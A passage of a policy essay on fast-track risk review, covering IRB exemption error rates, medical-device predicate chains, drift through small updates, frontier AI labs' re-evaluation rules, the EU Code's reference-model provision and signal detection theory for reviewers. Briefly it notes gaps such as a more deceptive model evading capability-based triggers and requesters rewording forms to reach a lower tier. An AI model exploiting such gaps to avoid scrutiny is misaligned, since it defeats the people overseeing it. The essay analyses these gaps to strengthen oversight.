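|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Of the 15 exempt protocols that didn't match, 10 should have had IRB review, six of them expedited and four by the full board. That means one in six of the 60 exempt protocols was under-classified, even though these studies had gone through the IRB system rather than relying on an investigator's word alone. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 28%, if the sample was representative.

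Even the low end is far above the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 AI requests. At an error rate of one in six, checking also takes much less work, because a second rater would find an under-classified study in about every sixth file, compared with one in about 170 in that example. Hall and colleagues measured compliance with the rules, not harm, and some of the ten studies might have passed a proper review unchanged.

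Full review also approves some studies with ethical problems. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes how the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments sampled 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people assessed each study's documents and rated its ethical problems from 1 (no concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or 5, and all of those posed more than minimal risk, which calls for full-board review. The committee deliberately included many radiation studies, so the 14% may not apply to research in general. But it suggests that sending a case to full review is only useful if full review is good at finding problems.

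In 2009, OHRP found that Howard University's IRB had approved numerous protocols while it still had substantive questions about how the researchers would carry them out.

### The same study before different boards

Several researchers have tested consistency by sending one study to many IRBs. In a test published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three protocols to 32 university IRBs, and 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. Many boards approved the flawed designs. Boards often objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify the same deficiencies. The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not an IRB's job. That would explain why boards approved the flawed designs, but not why they disagreed about what was wrong with the consent forms.

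Later tests used ordinary studies. *Applying the institutional review board data repository approach to manage ethical considerations* (Thayer, Rathkey and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments from 2007 and 2013 in which researchers submitted an identical medical-education proposal to several institutions. The IRBs differed in the type of review required, the time taken and the changes requested.

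Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study in which nurses at 14 hospitals used pocket cards to record everyday breakdowns in their work. The coordinating university's IRB had given the study expedited review and accepted verbal consent. One hospital relied on that decision, and the other 13 had their own IRBs review the study. Two of those 13 sent it to the full board, and 12 required written consent. All 14 hospitals approved the protocol without revisions. They had received the same template application, which should have made disagreement less likely. In this case, the review route affected the procedure much more than the result.

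Vague rules probably explain some of the variation. In the winter of 2002–2003, staff working for the National Academies searched the IRB websites of 47 research universities and found none with guidance on minimal risk beyond the Common Rule's own definition. Another explanation, from the sociologist Laura Stark, is that boards rely on local precedents. A board that compares each new study with its own past decisions can be consistent from year to year and still disagree with other boards.

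Federal policy now requires a single IRB for many studies that run at several sites. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes this policy as a response to duplicated and contradictory reviews. Using a single board saves work, but it removes disagreement between boards without showing which one was right. A company that replaced several AI review teams with one central team would likewise look more consistent, whether or not its decisions improved.

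IRBs can also be too strict. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined the policies of the top 50 research institutions and found "over-compliance", with many putting exempt studies through the same process as other research. Many also had no clearly stated policy on reviewing exempt studies. Adrienne Bonilla, a compliance officer at the University at Albany, told Young, a reporter on research ethics, that institutions worry about liability even when the regulations allow flexibility.

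This is consistent with the finding that one in six exemptions was wrong, because an institution can demand a lot of paperwork for every exempt study and still misjudge which studies qualify. But universities have different incentives from the Dutch organizations in the 2024 audit, because a university may be blamed if it exempts a harmful study, while its researchers bear most of the burden of a needless review.

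### An undercover submission

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the IRB system with a fraudulent study. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how investigators created fictitious companies, used counterfeit documents and invented a medical device. Bart Stupak, a member of Congress, told Medical Device Daily that the inquiry began after a commercial IRB allowed a study of the antibiotic Ketek to continue without examining reports of fraud. His committee wanted to know whether IRBs were rubber-stamping studies and whether researchers were shopping for the quickest and cheapest board.

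GAO sent the fake study to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected it, and Coast IRB in Colorado approved it. Coast announced a month later that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Coast's representative, Dueber, defended the approval by telling BioWorld that the study had looked low-risk and unremarkable, and that IRBs had no duty to check applicants' credentials. That is a fair point about the forged documents, since a test with forgeries partly measures whether reviewers verify identities rather than whether they can judge a study. But Stupak said that the other two boards had rejected the same study "out of hand", so there must have been reasons for doubt in the file.

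The three submissions show why inconsistent boards are a problem when applicants can choose among them, though they are far too few to estimate how often IRBs approve bad studies. Suppose each board has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular bad study. If the boards decide independently and don't learn of earlier refusals, an applicant who can try five boards has about a 41% chance of approval (1 minus 0.9 to the fifth power). An AI team could do something similar if it can resubmit a rejected request through another department, or keep rewording its answers until the form returns a low tier.

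### Whether scrutiny has declined

The surveys that the National Academies collected suggest that IRBs asked for more changes over the years, not fewer, as would be expected if their reviews had gradually become a formality. In 1969, 34% of biomedical IRBs in a survey of 300 had never modified or rejected a project. In 1974–75, IRBs at 61 institutions modified or asked for more information about half of the projects they reviewed. A study published in 1984 found that the IRB at one teaching hospital approved only 28% of new protocols without comment, although it rejected none outright.

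Later, Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016) reports that the panels requested changes to the consent form in 88% of those reviews. These studies measured different things at different institutions, so they don't form a trend, but they give no sign that boards drifted toward approving everything without scrutiny.

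The 1974–75 survey found that IRBs often modified consent forms, but the modified forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. In half of the reviews that Lidz and colleagues documented, the board did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. In 21% of the reviews of studies above minimal risk, the board did not discuss how to reduce the risk. A board can request changes to nearly every study and still skip the most important question, which is how the risks compare with the benefits. The project changes reported in the Australian pilot are therefore only modest evidence of careful review.

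The best long-term data come from the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose compliance officers audit all consent documents every year and each protocol every three years. *Effectiveness of Human Research Protection Program Performance Measurements* (Tsan and Nguyen, 2017) found that 21 of 25 measures improved between 2010 and 2016 and none got worse. The series continues in *Protecting human subjects participating in research* (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023), which covers 2010 to 2021, and *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025), which covers 2016 to 2024.

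| Year | Exempt share of active studies | Required consent missing | Serious, unexpected, research-related harms per 100 audited studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Not reported | 0.36% | 0.40 |
| 2016 | 6.1% | 0.03% | 0.39 |
| 2018 | 6.2% | 0.11% | 1.09 |
| 2021 | 15.8% | 0.39% | 0.37 |
| 2024 | 21.9% | 0.12% | 0.78 |

The growth in exempt studies follows a revision of the Common Rule that took effect in January 2019. It added exempt categories and ended yearly re-review for many low-risk studies, partly so that IRBs could focus on riskier ones. This makes the revision a rare real-world test of the main argument for fast lanes. The number of exempt studies at Veterans Affairs more than tripled, and the share of audited studies that needed continuing review fell from 83% to 47%. Serious harms showed no statistically significant trend in either direction, though they might have fallen if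 the freed time had made full review much better. Auditors recorded only 13 to 39 such events a year, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

Tsan concludes that the revision made protection worse. Missing consent quadrupled between 2016 and 2024, missing privacy authorizations rose by about half, and more investigators continued their research after IRB approval lapsed. Tsan first suspected the pandemic but now mostly blames the revision, because the problems persisted after 2022.

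The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The rate of missing consent was at its lowest in 2016, so almost any later year looks worse. It had already climbed to 0.11% in 2018, before the new rule, and was nearly the same in 2024. The number of studies with research during lapses rose from none in 2016 to two in 2024. Exempt studies also fall outside the Common Rule's consent requirements, so most of the missing consent forms probably came from studies that an IRB still reviewed.

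The more obvious danger of a wider exempt route is that more studies are exempted by mistake, which the Veterans Affairs measures don't track. If one in six exemptions were wrong in both 2016 and 2024, the number of wrongly exempted studies would have grown from about 160 to about 530. The real increase may be smaller, since the revised rule exempted some studies that had previously needed review. Tsan and Puglisi recommend that institutions periodically check whether their exempt studies qualify.

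Some evidence on volume comes from *Human Research Protection Programs at the Department of Veterans Affairs*, which compares programs with fewer than 50 active studies, 50 to 200, and more than 200. Size made no significant difference on 11 of 23 measures. On the other 12, small programs did best on five and medium-sized programs on seven, so large programs seem to have done best on none. But large programs may run riskier or more complicated studies, and the comparison doesn't show what happens when one program grows.

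None of these studies can establish whether IRB review protects people. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* summarizes a systematic review of 43 studies of US IRBs, the same number as in Abbott and Grady's 2011 review. The studies covered matters such as membership, cost, procedures and differences between boards' decisions. Tsan and Puglisi cite Abbott and Grady when they write that there is little or no evidence that IRBs protect research subjects effectively. They also explain that a randomized trial is impossible because federal rules forbid researchers to start non-exempt studies without approval, there is no widely accepted measure of protection, and withholding oversight could itself be unethical. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, adds that speed and administrative correctness are much easier to measure than the quality of a board's decisions.

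### What carries over to AI review

The error rate for exemptions is probably the most useful result for AI review. Exempt studies and fast-tracked AI uses are both rated from an applicant's description and a few broad categories. IRB offices had decades of practice with their categories, yet one in six exemptions in the sample was wrong. An organization that has never re-rated a sample of its fast-tracked AI uses has little reason to assume its ratings are much more accurate.

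IRBs are a less reliable guide to which way AI reviewers will err. Fear of liability pushes universities toward too much review, but AI teams mostly benefit from a low tier, so AI reviewers may need stronger safeguards than IRBs do against placing uses in too low a tier.

A research study also follows a written plan and eventually ends, and HHS recommends that institutions have a policy for changes that might make an exempt study non-exempt. An AI assistant, by contrast, can keep changing for years without anyone submitting a new plan. The figures from Hall and colleagues cover only the initial rating, so they don't show whether any uses became riskier later.

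Research participants usually know they are in a study, because someone asked for their consent, and they can complain if something goes wrong. A person whose benefits application went through an AI tool may not know the tool exists. The agency would then receive fewer complaints, and a wrong risk rating could last longer.

IRBs also answer to the federal government, which around 2000 temporarily suspended federally funded research at several major academic institutions for persistent and serious violations. Most internal AI review teams answer only to the organization whose projects they review, and no outside regulator routinely checks their low-risk ratings.

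## Approving something because it resembles an earlier approval

Many fast-track processes approve a request because it resembles one that passed before. If the agency's document-search assistant got full review last year, another office that wants the same assistant for its own shared drive can cite that approval and skip the review. US medical device regulators call the earlier product a predicate. Relying on a predicate saves reviewers from repeating work and keeps decisions consistent. Ethics boards follow their own precedents partly for the same reasons.

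The shortcut is sound if the predicate was safe and the differences don't matter. Either assumption can be wrong: the first assistant may have passed a careless review, or the second office's drive may hold medical files, which the first office's drive didn't. It is also a problem when the newly approved product becomes a predicate itself, because the next request then has to resemble only the latest version.

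### How small differences add up

Suppose the first version of an assistant makes a serious error, such as showing an employee someone else's private data, in 1 of every 1,000 requests, and reviewers accept that rate after a full review. A new version qualifies for fast-track approval if its error rate is at most 5% higher than the previous version's. Each update raises the error rate by 4%, perhaps because the assistant searches more folders or takes on another task.

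| Update | Errors per 1,000 requests | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 4% | 8% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 4% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.48 | 4% | 48% |
| 18 | 2.03 | 4% | 103% |

Every update passes without anyone breaking a rule, but after 18 updates the agency is running an assistant that makes twice as many serious errors as the version it reviewed.

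The agency could instead compare each update with the last version that had full review. If it kept the 5% limit, every second update would need full review, which defeats much of the purpose of a fast lane. With a 25% limit, every sixth update would need it, or three of the 18. No version in the fast lane would then be more than 25% worse than the last fully reviewed one.

Comparing a system with a much earlier version also makes changes easier to detect. To distinguish 1.04 errors per 1,000 requests from 1.00 by two standard errors, testers would need about five million requests on each version. To detect a doubling, they would need about 12,000 on each. An agency that tests each update only against its predecessor will therefore usually find no difference, even if there is one.

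Real products don't get steadily worse, and some updates fix more errors than they introduce. Drift requires changes that continue in one direction, and AI products do change this way because vendors keep adding capabilities and access to more data.

### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

The longest record of approval by resemblance comes from medical devices. Since 1976, US manufacturers have brought most moderate-risk devices to market by notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, that technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the device is at least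 as safe and effective as the predicate. For the riskiest devices, a manufacturer must normally show safety and effectiveness directly, which takes much longer and often requires clinical trials.

The first predicates were devices already on sale when the law changed. Congress let them stay on the market, and the FDA never systematically assessed most of them. The Institute of Medicine later reviewed the process at the FDA's request. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that 510(k) clearance was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective, and that reforms could not make it do so as long as the standard was equivalence to any earlier device. The report recommended replacing the process. The committee said clearance gave too little information to judge whether devices on the market were safe, but it did not claim they were unsafe. The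 FDA kept the process but said it was open to proposals for improving it.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant through a family tree of 95 devices going back more than five decades. The implant reached US patients without a clinical trial because it resembled earlier implants, which resembled even earlier ones. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. A British registry showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed a second operation within five years. The case shows how far a product can get from anything that doctors have tested in patients, although one bad implant does not give a failure rate for 510(k).

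The FDA is stricter about drift when a manufacturer modifies its own device. Under its 2017 guidance, the manufacturer should compare the modified device with the version the FDA last cleared, so small changes count together. But if the changes are large enough to need a new clearance, the modified device becomes a predicate once cleared, and the next comparison can start from there. The 25% limit in the assistant example works because each new starting point has had full review, whereas a 510(k) clearance is itself based on a comparison with an earlier device.

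### AI-enabled medical devices

Nearly all the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorized came through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices had a device without AI as their immediate predicate. Comparing a trained model with such a device reveals little about the model's typical weaknesses, such as poor performance on patients unlike those in its training data.

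In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that AI devices had been tested on real patient data. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorizations (43%). Only 22 were supported by a randomized trial.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation.

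If light review lets through faults that a trial would have found, we would expect early recalls. But early recalls could also happen because software makers can find and patch a fault sooner than a maker of hip implants can, and a patch may count as a recall. Neither study compares AI devices cleared through 510(k) with similar devices that had fuller review, and too few devices have had fuller review for a good comparison. The evidence is therefore strong that clearance often doesn't establish how well an AI device works on patients, but weaker that the 510(k) route causes the recalls.

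### Approvals that outlast the facts behind them

A new case can meet the definition of an approved category even though the conditions that justified it have changed. US environmental law lets an agency define a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that normally have no significant environmental effect and so need no individual study. The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, applied one to BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and approved the plan in April 2009. A year later the well blew out, killing eleven workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil by the government's estimate.

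The White House Council on Environmental Quality reviewed the agency's procedures in August 2010 and traced the exclusions for such plans to 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. Macondo fell within the excluded category, but unlike the older wells, it lay under about 5,000 feet of water, where a blowout is much harder to stop.

The agency had also relied on environmental studies of whole lease areas, but *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the spill, found that the agency had done no meaningful environmental review of the well itself. Such a review could have made the agency and BP plan for a large deepwater spill, though it might not have prevented the blowout, which the commission blamed on mistakes in cementing, pressure testing and other work by BP, Halliburton and Transocean.

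Boeing changed the 737 MAX after rating the hazard of one of its features. It had the MAX certified as an amended version of an airliner from 1967, so regulators concentrated on what was new. One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer. According to the Indonesian transport safety committee's 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing first assessed the hazard of an unintended activation when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and rated it "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same rating. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings activated it repeatedly on two flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

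The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect the change and that information about MCAS had reached separate groups of reviewers in fragments. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration's flight-test staff knew about the change while key certification engineers did not. The joint review recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. Someone reviewing an AI use from a list of changes since the last approval has a similar problem, because each change may look harmless even if the combination is not. For example, access to personnel files and permission to send email are much riskier together than apart.

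### How AI developers decide when to test again

The companies that build the most capable AI models must decide whether each new release needs a full evaluation or is similar enough to an earlier one to rely on its results. A full evaluation for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, can take weeks of expert work, and a company may want to release several variants of a model in that time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published rules for deciding which releases need fuller scrutiny.

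OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release that has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing report on safeguards covers the associated risks. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. The framework covers every "frontier model" that the company plans to release externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term. It also covers significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, if they make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable".

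OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to test a model to discover an unexpected increase, but the framework guarantees automated tests only for models it already covers. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

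A footnote says that models derived from one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This exemption has become less useful as OpenAI's models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship and two cheaper models, all treated as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, so models derived from them do not qualify. However, OpenAI may now have a safeguards report that already addresses High risks, in which case a minor new model that is also High could fall outside the framework's general test.

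Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. A later version needs another assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google DeepMind believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

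To apply the first condition, Google DeepMind runs a lighter check on various checkpoints (saved states of a model) after later rounds of training. It compares them with the last checkpoint that had the full assessment, so small gains add up until they count as material. This fixed comparison stops the drift in the assistant example. Running the lighter check before deciding whether to repeat the full assessment also avoids some of the circularity in OpenAI's rule.

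However, the conditions depend on capability, so a version that was no more capable but more willing to deceive its users would not meet the first condition. Google DeepMind also gives no number for "material". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, welcomes the update overall but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

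Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on scheduled reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, though it may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, a new public model needs its own published risk analysis only if Anthropic determines it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly. For models Anthropic uses only internally, the test is instead whether their risks significantly exceed those it has analyzed before.

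Anthropic's October 2024 policy was more specific. It required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition guarded directly against the accumulation of small changes. Regular Risk Reports now partly serve that purpose, because one will normally cover a public model within about six months. But an analysis in a system card can also set a new comparison point between reports. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and each with a brief published analysis, might therefore never trigger the "significantly more capable" test.

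All three companies' rules are better suited to catching one large increase in capability than a series of small ones. In August 2026, internal tests of OpenAI's Astra, then an upcoming model, showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. If the same advances had been spread over a dozen small updates, it would have been much harder to decide which update called for that response.

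Comparing a new model with its predecessor is fine if the developer also tests the new model against a fixed threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking and describes the overall safety approach as similar to that for earlier models in the series. But GPT-5.4 Thinking was also OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability.

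### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows approval by resemblance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, reduces the duties of providers of the most advanced models when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Providers make the comparison separately for each kind of risk, so a model might qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation risk.

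A reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The provider must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The provider does not reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
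- Its scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's scores.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The provider may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk. It must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

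| Duty | Ordinary advanced model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own risk assessment before release | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with reasons for claiming the status |
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Yes, unless the provider can't find qualified ones | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No |
| Updated report at least every six months | Yes, for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions | No, if it qualifies for every identified risk |
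| Published summary of the report | If needed to assess or reduce risk | No |

The reductions mostly remove outside scrutiny. A provider that wrongly judges its model to be similar still does its own assessment, but it can release the model without evaluation by independent experts, who might have noticed the mistake. The AI Office can check the provider's reasons and ask for more evidence, so its staff become the main outside check on these claims. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

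The provision for older models resembles the treatment of medical devices in 1976. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced models on the EU market. All three predate the Code, so they can serve as reference models without having gone through its assessment. The comparison is a little unfair, because the developers of these models had tested them for severe risks before release. Old reference models also become less useful as new models outscore them.

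It is less clear whether providers can build a chain, with each similarly safe model serving as the reference for the next. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment, and the Code elsewhere treats a similarly safe model as exempt from parts of it. That suggests a similarly safe model can't become the next reference. But the Code doesn't say so outright, and a provider could argue that its model completed everything required of it. If the AI Office accepted this argument, the allowance for minor increases could work like the 4% steps in the assistant example.

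The Code has one protection that 510(k) lacks. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the duties it skipped for the newer model. Under 510(k), a medical device keeps its clearance even if the device it was compared with is recalled.

Companies can also loosen a similarity test when they restate it. The Code waives the six-month update if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, such as its access to tools, "have not changed". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how it complies, waives the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". "Materially" leaves room for judgment, and the summary's test omits propensities and affordances. These differences may come from summarizing, since OpenAI gives the AI Office a fuller document.

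### GPT-4.1 and the choice of comparison

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework on April 15 and describes the launch of o3 and o4-mini that week as the first under that framework.

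GPT-4.1 differed substantially from GPT-4o, the model many customers were using. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that GPT-4.1 also scored 21.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February, even though it had initially said that model, too, was not a frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported no significant increase in safety risk "compared to existing models".

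Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing a company's safety testing. Jurinčić of the security company SplxAI told CyberScoop that the distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models mattered less than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI kept comparing GPT-4.1 with its most popular model for businesses, so Jurinčić expected many companies to switch. SplxAI's team needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well with the new model. A less technical company would probably reuse its old instructions and end up with new vulnerabilities.

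OpenAI gave a fuller reply in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a website with safety test results for its models. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety considerations differed from those of a frontier model.

For the most severe risks, this is a good argument. OpenAI had found that o3 was below the High threshold in every category it tracked, so a less capable model was very probably below it too. But GPT-4.1 came out two days before o3's system card, so outsiders could not have checked the comparison at the time. The argument also doesn't address Jurinčić's worry about how the model would behave under a customer's existing instructions, because a less capable model can still be easier to misuse.

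OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in its marketing, where it presented the model as a major improvement, and with o3 in its safety argument, where it presented the model as nothing new. Both comparisons were accurate, but customers were replacing GPT-4o, so they needed to know how GPT-4.1's safety differed from that model's. Under the EU Code, a provider could now make a similar argument for a new model by choosing a more capable one as the reference. It would have to explain the choice to the AI Office but would not have to publish a summary for its customers.

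## How reviewers' attention falls when almost everything passes

An approving officer can miss a problem with a request even when the form is honest and the risk tier is correct. This is more likely when nearly every earlier request was fine. Boredom is part of the reason, but even a tireless officer trying to make as few mistakes as possible would miss a larger share of problems as they became rarer.

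### The arithmetic of rare problems

Psychologists analyze decisions like the officer's with signal detection theory. It measures how well someone can tell bad cases from good ones separately from how much evidence they want before they object.

Suppose the officer reads each file and scores how suspicious it seems. Sound requests score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Flawed requests have a higher average and the same standard deviation. The distance between the two averages is the officer's discriminability, written d' ("d-prime"). At a d' of 0, the officer can't tell the two groups apart. At a d' of 2, the average flawed request looks more suspicious than about 98% of sound ones.

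The officer objects to every request that scores above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more flawed requests but also causes more false alarms, which are objections to sound requests.

The best threshold depends on p, the share of requests that are flawed. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is for a flawed request than for a sound one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the officer does best by objecting only when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, the prior odds that a request is sound. The ratio must exceed 1 if half the requests are flawed, and 99 if 1% are.

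For these bell curves, the threshold score is d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d'. With a d' of 2, the threshold is 1.0 when half the requests are flawed and 3.3 when 1% are. Flawed requests score 2 on average, so the share of them that falls below the threshold rises from 16% to 90%.

| Flawed requests per 1,000 | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Share of flaws missed | Flaws missed | Sound requests stopped |
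|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 16% | 79 | 79 |
| 100 | 1 | 54% | 54 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 56% | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 16% | 2 | 158 |

If only 1% of requests were flawed, an officer who kept the threshold at 1.0 would catch eight of the ten flaws in 1,000 requests but stop 157 sound requests. If the two kinds of error really are equally bad, missing nine flaws is better than stopping that many sound requests.

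A missed flaw is usually worse than a false alarm, since a privacy breach does more harm than a needless question to the team. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the likelihood ratio required for an objection falls to a tenth of what it was when the two errors were equally bad, and the officer misses 56% of flaws. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the miss rate is back to 16%, but the officer also stops 158 sound requests. An organization that wants few misses therefore has to tolerate many needless objections. If managers complain about each one, they push their officers toward the policy that misses 90% of flaws.

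Better evidence also helps the officer catch flawed requests. If the officer gets a list of the folders the document-search assistant will index, instead of the team's description of them, d' might rise from 2 to 3. If missing a flawed request is as bad as flagging a sound one, and 1% of requests are flawed, the miss rate would then fall from 90% to 51%.

Under this model, sorting requests into risk tiers also reduces the number of risky requests missed, apart from any time it saves. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 requests were risky. An officer with a d' of 2 who read all 1,000 unsorted would miss about 34 risky requests under the equal-cost policy. After sorting, full review contains 45 risky requests among 140, and the same officer would miss about 12. Even if nobody caught the five risky requests in the fast lane, the total missed would be 17, half as many. This assumes that the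 officer learns something that wasn't on the form. An officer who only rereads the form's answers would gain much less.

### Experiments with rare targets

In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers act as airport screeners, searching mock baggage X-rays for target objects. The Association for Psychological Science reports that when targets appeared less often, they spent less time searching and missed more of them. Cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

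Many later experiments have found the same thing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

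*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their d' did not reliably change. The model predicts this for someone adjusting sensibly to the odds. Professionals shifted their thresholds about as much as novices did. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

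Sensible adjustment is probably only part of the explanation. People who have answered "no" hundreds of times may do so again before they have finished looking. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Incentives help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people better at finding rare targets, but rarity still influenced them more than the rewards did.

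### Is reading a risk file like searching an image?

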